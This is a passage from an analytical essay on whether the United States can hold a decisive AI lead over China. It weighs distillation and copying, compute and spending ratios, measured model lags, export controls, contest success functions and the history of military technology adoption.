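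The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. Both came out months after the January 2025 release of R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. They could have contributed to later versions, but not to the original R1.

The accused companies have said little, but others have defended them. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported no public response from the three laboratories named in February, and Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called distillation common practice across the industry and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".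 Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate and uses it on its own models, but complains that the companies used fraudulent accounts and broke its terms of service. China's foreign ministry called the September charges "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance. Neither reply addresses Anthropic's counts, which outsiders can't check.

Some analysts give more credit to engineering. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group, who says that Chinese laboratories, short of chips, found ways to make attention about ten times less complex, while American ones at first just used more compute. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of a text to all the others, and it takes more compute as texts get longer. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses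 use AI, finds that Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost, but that American models are still better at the hardest ones.

Distillation and efficient methods could both have contributed to the Chinese firms' progress. Anthropic's records may show how much data the firms collected, but not how much that data improved their models. Cutting off the firms' access to American models would put them further behind if most of their progress came from distillation, but would do little if it came from efficient methods. American laboratories can also adopt those methods, and they have more chips to use them on.

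Cutting off access would be difficult. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a profitable grey market that sells American AI to Chinese students, programmers and hobbyists. This trade also produces records of their conversations, which AI developers can buy. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers it fairly easy to stop developers from collecting a model's answers directly, but much harder to stop them from buying other people's conversations. China has also threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its AI models.

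### How close copying brings a follower

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think catching up may well be easier than advancing the frontier. If returns to compute and data diminish, each further step takes the leader more compute and data, while the follower can also learn from the leader's models. They picture AI progress as numbered levels and suggest that a developer at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. If so, copying protects a follower as long as it keeps the gap small, even if it never fully catches up. They call it an open question whether any developer could get far enough ahead to dominate, because better AI might keep finding better algorithms and so escape the diminishing returns.

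Abiri is more confident that leads will be short, and therefore argues against giving up safety rules for speed. Falling costs are weaker evidence for short leads than they seem, because they are examples of the access effect, which doesn't by itself shrink a lead. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later, and the price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Better evidence is that Chinese models drew close to American ones on public tests with about a tenth of the computing infrastructure, though some of those tests have a maximum score.

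A rough calculation shows how much copying might achieve. Take the leader that outspends its follower 9 to 1 while both triple their budgets every year, and suppose each side's algorithms also become three times as efficient every year. Without copying, the follower is two years behind. Now suppose the follower can copy every method after ten months, with seven spent working out the method, as with AlphaFold 2, and three spent training a model. Suppose also that distillation helps the follower as much as tripling its compute would, which is one reading of "several-fold".

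| What the follower copies | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Time lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81-fold | 24 months |
| Methods, after ten months | 22-fold | 17 months |
| Methods, immediately | 9-fold | 12 months |
| Methods after ten months, plus distillation | 7.5-fold | 11 months |

Copying cuts the lag in the last row by more than half, but even a follower that copies methods instantly and perfectly stays a year behind, because copying doesn't supply any chips. The calculation also favors the follower by assuming that the leader copies nothing from it.

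To pass the leader, a follower needs more compute or an important discovery of its own. Research is the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable, according to Epoch AI, so a firm that avoids part of that cost by copying has more to spend on risky research of its own. A breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could then put it ahead, at least until others copied it.

### Lessons from fighter aircraft

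Followers have found modern weapons much harder to copy than software. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, compare two attempts to match a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleships. China struggled for decades to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, although it benefited from foreign investment, global trade and massive cyber espionage.

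They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and a tiny fault in one of them can ruin the whole aircraft. Three screws protruding by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. A follower therefore needs its own laboratories, test sites and skilled workers, known as absorptive capacity, before it can use a stolen design. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't precise enough to produce them. Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning engineers have it from experience and could not write it down.

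In a 2019 interview with *The Diplomat*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli thought imitation had become far harder but not impossible, and that some countries might catch up with time (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*). Political scientists had objected that a determined state will find a way. Mauro Gilli answered that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

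The comparison with jets fits some parts of AI better than others. A thief with a jet's blueprint still has to work out how to build the jet, but stolen model weights work as well as the originals on suitable chips. Training the next model does take tacit knowledge, so the thief may have to keep stealing new weights. Tacit knowledge matters most for the factories that make advanced chips, which are what a follower with too little compute needs most.

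### When there are no researchers to hire

Most of these channels depend on people who know the leader's methods or on products that the leader sells. In a discussion of Davidson's essay on outgrowing the world, Kokotajlo argued that followers might lose access to both once AI does the research. Rivals cannot plant a spy among AI systems in a data centre or hire those systems away. A leader with better AI could also defend its networks better. It would keep its best models for its own use and sell the second best.

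He also repeated his older argument that copying by people would not speed up along with research. If the leader's research moves a hundred times as fast as before, a follower that needs six months to take apart and copy a product ends up with technology that is fifty years out of date, measured at the old pace of progress.

Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but doubted that it had ever mattered as much as the sale and publicity of models such as o1. He also pointed out that the followers would have AI too, and he saw no reason why it should speed up copying less than inventing, since copying starts with more clues. Kokotajlo replied that this holds only if the two sides' AI is similar. Davidson conceded that in a fast enough software explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that reverse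 engineering might then be too slow. He still expected the followers to get almost equally good AI when the explosion ended, and they could use it to catch up if building the new factories and robots took many more years.

Withholding the best models would be expensive for a leader that depends on revenue from selling them. In June 2026 the American government briefly put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models. Uren thinks these would probably have stopped distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. A state that paid for its own AI programme could accept the lost revenue more easily than a company could. To prevent theft, it would still need security at the fourth or fifth level on the scale Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe.

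## What unequal spending on AI has produced so far

The rough figures above suggest that a follower that copies well should end up about a year behind a leader that outspends it 9 to 1. The United States has outspent China by roughly that ratio, and Chinese models have usually been less than a year behind. This record covers only 2023 to the end of 2026. People did most of the research for much of that time, so the record is better evidence of what money buys and how fast followers copy than of what happens when AI improves itself.

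### How large the spending lead is

Dan Wang's *America and China*, published in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency in November 2026, puts US AI compute at roughly seven times China's. Parrack, writing two weeks earlier, puts it at nine times. Nobody knows the Chinese total well. The estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* varied so much that the newsletter urged Washington to monitor cloud companies. Counting China's compute requires converting many kinds of chip into one unit and deciding whether to include smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

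But individual laboratories, not countries, train models. The Institute for Progress put the ratio of American to Chinese compute at about 10 to 1 in December 2026, counting only the five largest laboratories on each side. Parrack's comparison of one leading American laboratory with one Chinese counterpart gives 3.5 to 1. Both figures could be right if, for example, the five American laboratories had equal compute and the one Chinese laboratory had a little over half of the Chinese five's total. The figures may also differ because they rest on different guesses.

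Capital spending looks more lopsided. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to the Washington think tank Brookings, while Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. That is a ratio of 37 to 1, but it compares four companies with one. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much as Alibaba. Much of the American spending also goes to data centres that these companies rent to others.

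The widest gap is in chip production. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that American production in 2026 will be equivalent to about 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips. Huawei, China's main producer, will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000.

| What is compared | American lead |
|---|---|
| National AI compute | 7 or 9 to 1 |
| Five largest laboratories on each side | about 10 to 1 |
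| One leading laboratory on each side | about 3.5 to 1 |
| Capital spending, average of four companies against Alibaba | about 9 to 1 |
| AI chips produced in 2026 | between 43 and 111 to 1 |

Chinese laboratories are much better supplied than the last row suggests because they don't depend on Huawei. Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI report that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

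For building the best model, the compute gap between individual laboratories matters most, unless China pools its laboratories' compute and the United States doesn't. For running AI across an economy, the national total matters more, and there the American advantage could exceed 9 to 1. Parrack imagines China, with one unit of compute to America's nine, putting half of it into research. If an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

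### How far behind Chinese models have been

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to December 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of AI models. In November 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, was the most capable from China so far but still behind the leading American models. In April 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the leading American ones.

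In July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and many people thought China had caught up. On the 35 tests Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three American models were less than two months old. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on Epoch's index, between the scores of two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old.

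Later estimates put China further behind. In November, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months and blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

| Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Best models on Epoch's index | 7 on average, 4 to 14 |
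| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | about 8 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| November 2026 | Wang's overall estimate | 6 to 9 |

The lag has moved up and down with individual releases, and at the end of 2026 it was close to its average since 2023. It has not closed, nor has it shown the steady growth one would expect if the lead, measured in time, were compounding. Some Chinese experts see a much bigger change. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, quoted in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), says China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. Epoch's record since 2023 supports neither figure.

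In a 2025 report, Egan expected the country with the most compute to pull further ahead. So far that has been true of chips, and Wang also finds that the compute gap between countries is still widening. But the gap between their models has not widened.

The gap in capability can grow, however, even when the lag in time stays steady. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has usually advanced by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. The frontier must therefore have been moving faster in early 2026, at about two points a month, so each month of lag meant a larger gap in capability than before.

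### Why the measures disagree

The gap between the best American and Chinese models looks nearly closed when expressed as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on public benchmarks and found that the best Chinese models were 9 percent behind in May 2026 and 6 percent behind in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). By October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, China Daily was reporting a gap of about 3 percent. Stanford's AI Index had already called the gap "effectively closed" in March, when it was 2.7 percent on a different measure.

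These numbers are weak evidence that anything besides test scores has converged, because many benchmarks have a maximum score. China Daily itself quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, as saying that Chinese models are broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use.

The same problem explains the two July entries for Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scores them from 0 to 100 and gives 58 percent of the weight to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems. Epoch's index has no upper limit. It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how well that benchmark separates models of similar ability, then finds the ability level that best fits all of a model's results. From the trend on Artificial Analysis's index, scaling01 calculated that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027.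 On Epoch's index, the trend lines never crossed. Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year and OpenAI 14, compared with 16 for Zhipu and 14 for Moonshot.

Moonshot's choice of tests also favored K3. Twelve of its 35 benchmarks concerned images and 12 concerned agents, while none covered hacking, biology or very long texts. K3 scored 32.2 percent on hacking tests run by the American and British governments, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack. K3 also trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems.

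K3 did match the best American model at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Faster kernels let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, so this skill can help AI speed up AI research. The overall lag is therefore an average of lags that vary widely by skill, and the military value of a lead depends on which skills it covers.

Unreleased models are another source of error, because any count that starts at release misses the time a laboratory already had the model. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected outsiders got access. scaling01 suspected that American laboratories were holding back their best models in July because they were unsure of the law, and predicted that the apparent Chinese catch-up would vanish once they released them. Something like that seems to have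 happened. In July only two models scored above K3 on Artificial Analysis's index. By 4 December its successor, K3.1 Pro, trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), although it had matched one American model within 93 days.

Accidents have also shortened the American lead. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. These delays had little to do with how much OpenAI spent.

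The figures above measure the lag backward, as the time since American models reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The lag can also be measured forward, as the time China will take to match today's best American model. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, even though K3's backward lag was only about five months. The forward lag is longer when the leader has just made a large jump, and it is what matters to a leader deciding how much time it has. But it is a forecast, and scaling01's range ran from under nine months to more than 14.

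Distillation distorts the lag in a different way. It really does shorten the lag, by making Chinese models better, but the shorter lag depends on access to American models. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into those that come from its own compute, talent and data and those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models. They ask what would happen to the gap if American laboratories slowed down. A follower that relied mainly on distillation would slow down too.

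No one has measured the two parts. scaling01 noticed that since autumn 2025 the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster on Artificial Analysis's index than American ones ever had, despite having less compute. The difference remained after correcting for the index's ceiling. Distillation could explain it, but so could training aimed at well-known tests, the fact that following is generally easier than leading, or the choice of the two fastest-rising Chinese laboratories for the comparison.

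### The lag that spending alone predicts

If both sides triple their inputs every year and nobody copies, a 9 to 1 lead in research and training budgets puts the leader two years ahead, and a 3.5 to 1 lead puts it about 14 months ahead. The longest lag in Epoch's record is 14 months, and the average is seven. Under the same assumptions, a spending ratio of only 1.9 to 1 would produce a seven-month lag.

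Copying can account for the difference. The table extends the last section's rough calculation to the 3.5 to 1 ratio between single laboratories.

| What the follower copies | Lag at 9 to 1 | Lag at 3.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 14 months |
| Methods, after ten months | 17 months | 12 months |
| Methods after ten months, plus distillation | 11 months | 6 months |

The last figure falls within the range that most observers report. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the benefit assumed for distillation is a guess, and a lower spending ratio or faster copying of methods would fit the reports equally well. If the guess is about right, stopping distillation altogether, which is roughly what tilmanr and Schaeffer think deserves attention, would double the lag to a year, but the lag would still be fixed.

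The observed lag might also understate the eventual advantage, because American capital spending has risen very quickly and a new spending lead takes a few years to have its full effect. If so, some of the advantage from the chips of 2025 and 2026 has yet to appear. This explanation would look weak if the lag were still four to nine months in 2028, after two more years of a widening compute gap.

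### Firms that spent more and firms that spent less

The weak link between spending and results is even clearer in individual models. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train some of the best models of 2025, though its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Training compute | Epoch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
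| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used almost 90 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, and the two models scored about the same. With equally good methods, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use would have put Grok 3 about 29 points ahead. Grok 4 did much better and came out slightly above the best OpenAI model of that spring. But a month later OpenAI passed it with GPT-5, on perhaps an eighth of the training compute, and within the same month as Grok 4 Alibaba had come within about two points of it on a hundredth. The margins of error on those two scores overlap.

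Money still matters. These figures cover only the training of the finished model. OpenAI had spent most of its research compute on experiments, so GPT-5 was cheap to train partly because OpenAI had already paid to find out how. DeepSeek and Moonshot may owe some of their low training costs to data from American models. xAI's money bought it a place near the frontier very quickly, but its experience counts against the idea that a newcomer can buy the lead with one enormous training run.

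Meta is one of the four companies that account for the $650 billion, but it was not among the leading American laboratories in scaling01's July 2026 comparison, which were Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Google, also one of the four, had by then fallen behind Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index. Both companies are still competing, and Meta is reportedly one of several American developers working on models with about 10 trillion parameters, which would be more than three times the size of Kimi K3.

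Kimi K3 is a poor example of a cheap challenger, because Moonshot came closer to the frontier partly by building bigger models, as the leaders do. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, and scaling01 thinks the American models it beat on some tests were smaller or about as large. K3 also needs more written reasoning to reach its answers, so using it takes more computing than you would expect from its scores.

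All these comparisons have some selection bias, because the many developers that spent little and failed get almost no coverage. DeepSeek and Moonshot show that a laboratory with a small fraction of the leaders' compute can come within months of them, but not that this usually happens, and neither has yet held the overall lead. Among the top American firms, the ranking has changed often, so no single company's spending has kept the others from overtaking it.

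### Whether the spending lead can last

China would fall much further behind the United States in compute if its laboratories had to rely on Chinese chips. Suppose the United States starts with 9 units of compute and triples its stock each year, while China starts with 1 and adds only 2 percent of what the United States adds, which is near the top of the estimates for Huawei's output. The ratio rises to 20 to 1 after one year and 33 to 1 after two, and China's lag grows from two years to more than three. This is one of the few realistic ways the spending ratio itself could rise, and it depends on keeping foreign chips out of China.

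Chinese chips also lag in quality. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) compared the published plans of Nvidia and Huawei and found that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The Hudson Institute says Huawei's newest chip still lags one that Nvidia released in 2022. Blablová and Rahman find that Chinese hardware is closing the gap on several measures of computing power and data transfer, but they expect bottlenecks to keep China from leaping ahead. Wang thinks Chinese chips need at least another decade to come close.

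American policy has been less steady than these forecasts require. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025, allowed them again in July and approved sales of the more powerful H200 in December. The Chinese government restricts purchases of Nvidia chips so that Chinese companies will buy domestic ones. This hurts the country's AI laboratories now, though it may eventually help its chipmakers.

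Analysts disagree about whether the controls have worked. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, calls them a cautionary tale because the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of tightening restrictions. It suggests that the restrictions may have sped up China's progress. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes the controls' shortcomings to late and leaky enforcement, but argues that they still slowed China substantially. In RAND's view, the controls limit a country's whole AI industry more than they limit any one training run.

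The scale of training runs supports RAND on this point. OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Even the lowest estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is more than twice that number, measured in units of a much stronger chip. A country that concentrates its chips can therefore complete a few large runs even if it has far fewer than it needs for experiments and customers. CSIS also cites forecasts that a single run could take millions of chips by 2030, and a national shortage would then limit the best model too. The narrowing that Lawfare describes doesn't settle the argument, because no one knows how close Chinese models would be if China had been able to buy all the chips it wanted.

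China has the advantage in electricity. By Wang's figures, it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. It also has 39 nuclear plants under construction, while the United States has none. Abundant power lets a country make do with less efficient chips, as long as it has enough of them. China is short of chips for now, so its spare power does little to close the gap in compute. If China solved its chip shortage, or if American data centres ran out of power first, the American lead in compute could shrink quickly. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run because of its power supply, but he has changed his mind over the past year as the compute gap widened and the Chinese economy weakened.

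The American lead also depends on investors. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. So far, investors expecting future income have funded more of the lead than actual income has, so the feedback from revenue to chips is weaker than RAND's model of decisive economic advantage assumes.

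Chinese competition could further weaken the position of American laboratories. According to Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in late 2024 and about 61 percent of use among its top models in 2026. But OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around, and cheap models bring in little revenue per word. American laboratories still earn far more than their Chinese competitors.

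Growth at the recent pace can't continue for long. If the four American companies tripled their $650 billion in spending every year, they would be spending almost $6 trillion in 2028, close to a fifth of American output. The effect of a slowdown on the lag would depend on who slowed. If both sides' inputs grew by only 20 percent a year, a 3.5 to 1 lead would put the follower almost seven years behind without copying, instead of 14 months. If American laboratories stopped raising their budgets while Chinese ones kept tripling theirs, the same lead would disappear in 14 months. Chinese laboratories could do that only with far more chips than Huawei can make at present, so the outcome would depend heavily on what Washington allowed Nvidia to sell.

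## From better AI to decisive power

A state that leads in AI has better software than its rivals. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, it has to turn that software into weapons, intelligence and industrial output that can overcome its rivals' all-out resistance, including their use of nuclear weapons. The size of the lead it needs depends partly on how reliably superior resources win a contest, which economists have tried to express in a formula.

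### From resources to a chance of winning

A contest success function converts the resources each side commits to a contest into its chance of winning, or into its share of the prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two such functions, which he applies to lawsuits and election campaigns as well as wars. In the more common one, only the ratio of the two sides' resources matters:

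p = F^m/(F^m + G^m)

The leader commits F, the follower commits G, and p is the leader's chance of winning. The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in resources is.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a 2 to 1 advantage | Chance of winning with a 9 to 1 advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 75% |
| 1 | 67% | 90% |
| 2 | 80% | 99% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

The last row matches Frederick Lanchester's 1916 combat equations, in which the larger force always wins after adjusting for fighting quality.

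These percentages apply to the forces that each side commits, not to its AI budget. Military strength also depends on ships, fuel, ammunition and trained people. Suppose, for illustration, that strength rises with the 0.3 power of AI resources and that the two sides are otherwise equal. A 9 to 1 lead in AI then makes the leader 1.9 times as strong. With m at 1, its chance of winning is 66 percent, compared with 90 percent for a 9 to 1 lead in forces.

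Hirshleifer's alternative formula uses the difference between the two forces:

p = 1/(1 + e^(k(G − F)))

The constant k measures how much an extra unit of force is worth. The two formulas give very different results when both sides grow at the same rate. The table uses m = 1 and k = 0.04.

| Leader's forces | Follower's forces | Leader's chance, ratio formula | Leader's chance, difference formula |
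|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 58% |
| 45 | 5 | 90% | 83% |
| 90 | 10 | 90% | 96% |
| 180 | 20 | 90% | 99.8% |

With the difference formula, a constant 9 to 1 lead makes victory almost certain once the forces are large enough. This somewhat supports the claim that a constant spending lead must eventually become decisive, but only if k stays the same while both forces grow twentyfold.

Hirshleifer thinks the ratio formula suits open battlefields, where both sides have full information and their weapons never lose effectiveness, and the difference formula suits wars in which the weaker side has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. In the second kind of war, a side that doesn't fight may still keep something, so it may prefer to submit. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits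 about 66 units, and the other commits nothing but still keeps about 7 percent of the prize.

### Why the poorer side fights harder

Each side also decides how much of its wealth to commit. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observed that poorer combatants often gain on richer ones because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into the fight.

A simple example shows why. The richer side has 90 units of resources and the poorer side has 10. Each side splits its units between production and fighting, and the fighting determines how they share their combined output. A side with few resources can add little to that output by producing, but it can take a good deal of it by fighting. The table shows what happens if each side chooses the split that gives it the highest income, given what the other does.

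| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side spends on fighting | Poorer side spends on fighting | Resulting income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 22.4 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 3 | 20.8 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 9.0 to 1 |
| 4 | 19.2 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 13.7 to 1 |

The poorer side puts all its resources into the fight, while the richer side never puts in more than a quarter of its own. The poorer side ends up relatively better off than it started if m is below 3, and the richer side does if m is above 3. *The Paradox of Power*, a later chapter by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith on laboratory experiments, reaches the same general conclusion, that the richer side gains only if conflict is decisive enough.

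The example assumes that the two sides fight over everything they produce, which is more extreme than most rivalries between states. Still, it identifies m as something that an AI lead would have to change. AI could raise m as well as the leader's resources if it let the stronger side find and hit almost any target, but m might fall if AI mostly helped the weaker side to hide.

### How armed forces adopt a technology

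A better model adds to military strength only after armed forces have bought systems that use it, factories have built them, commanders have worked out how to fight with them and soldiers have trained. The inventor of a technology can fail at these later stages. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it had the world's best battleships and at first wanted carriers mainly for planes that would spot targets for those battleships. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed naval warfare. Horowitz (2018) warns in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the United States could make Britain's mistake with AI.

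The political scientist Michael Horowitz explained such cases with adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, the theory is that the spread of a military innovation depends mostly on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Carrier warfare required a lot of money and reorganisation, so most navies gave up competing, sided with the United States, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to use against carriers. Nuclear weapons took a lot of money but little reorganisation, and even a crude one made its owner much more powerful.

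Horowitz thought in 2018 that AI would spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armed forces if they could use much the same algorithms as shops and banks. The leaders would keep their advantage for longer if the most important military uses came out of defence research, or took so much computing power that only the richest countries could afford them. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects first-mover advantages to be limited in most areas because AI is a general-purpose technology. Both of his 2018 cases have since partly come true. Anyone can download a capable Chinese model, but very few organisations can afford to train a frontier model or run millions of copies.

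Slow adoption can cancel a lead. If the leader takes five years to bring a new capability into general use, and a follower that is seven months behind takes four, the follower finishes five months earlier.

### What electricity suggests about AI

Economists call electricity a general-purpose technology because it kept improving, found uses almost everywhere and made other technologies more valuable. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use its history to predict how AI will affect armed forces. Factories that only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. They gained much more once they had rebuilt the plant so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces adapted just as slowly. Inventors developed the dynamo and the steam turbine generator in the 1870s and 1880s, but electricity took many decades to spread through the military branches, which used it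 in radios, searchlights, submarines and the aiming of guns. It also strengthened armies indirectly, by making the factories that supplied them more productive.

Ding and Dafoe don't conclude that followers will catch up during this long delay. Russia was the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit the technology as fully as Britain did. Russia took until about 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. A country can buy or copy one weapon, but it needs engineers, power stations and suppliers to use electricity throughout its forces. If AI works the same way, a lead will take longer to matter than Anthropic or Aschenbrenner expects, but it may also last longer.

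Jeffrey Ding developed the economic side of this argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He credits the rise of great powers to their adoption of general-purpose technologies across many sectors (Wellisz 2024, *Tomorrow's Electricity*). Many historians instead credit their dominance of a few leading industries, such as textiles or chemicals. According to a review in Asia Policy (2025), Ding argues that one power overtakes another by putting a general-purpose technology to use faster, and that where it was invented matters less.

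On this view, how each country uses AI over the following decades matters more than how many months Chinese models trail American ones. China seems to be planning accordingly. In testimony published by Brookings, an expert told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and are not aiming for AGI. But Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies through its economy. If so, the United States, which has the most compute, may also be better at adopting AI.

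Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, offer a way to tell which parts of the AI industry matter most in a rivalry between states. They multiply three factors: how important an asset is, how far its benefits or risks extend beyond the firms that handle it, and how far one nation can keep those effects from its rivals. An asset that scores zero on any factor therefore isn't strategic, however useful it is. A published model can be extremely important and still score close to zero on the last factor, because rivals can download it. Advanced chips score higher on that factor. Ding and Dafoe list integrated circuits among goods with few suppliers and few substitutes, like the Chilean nitrates that Germany needed for explosives in the First World War but couldn't import because of a British blockade.

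In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole. They expect its transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and recommend that governments promote its diffusion. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI transforms the world within a few years. A critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that a slow transformation can still be unprecedented. Slow adoption doesn't by itself rule out a decisive advantage, but it gives rivals more time to respond.

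### AI as labour

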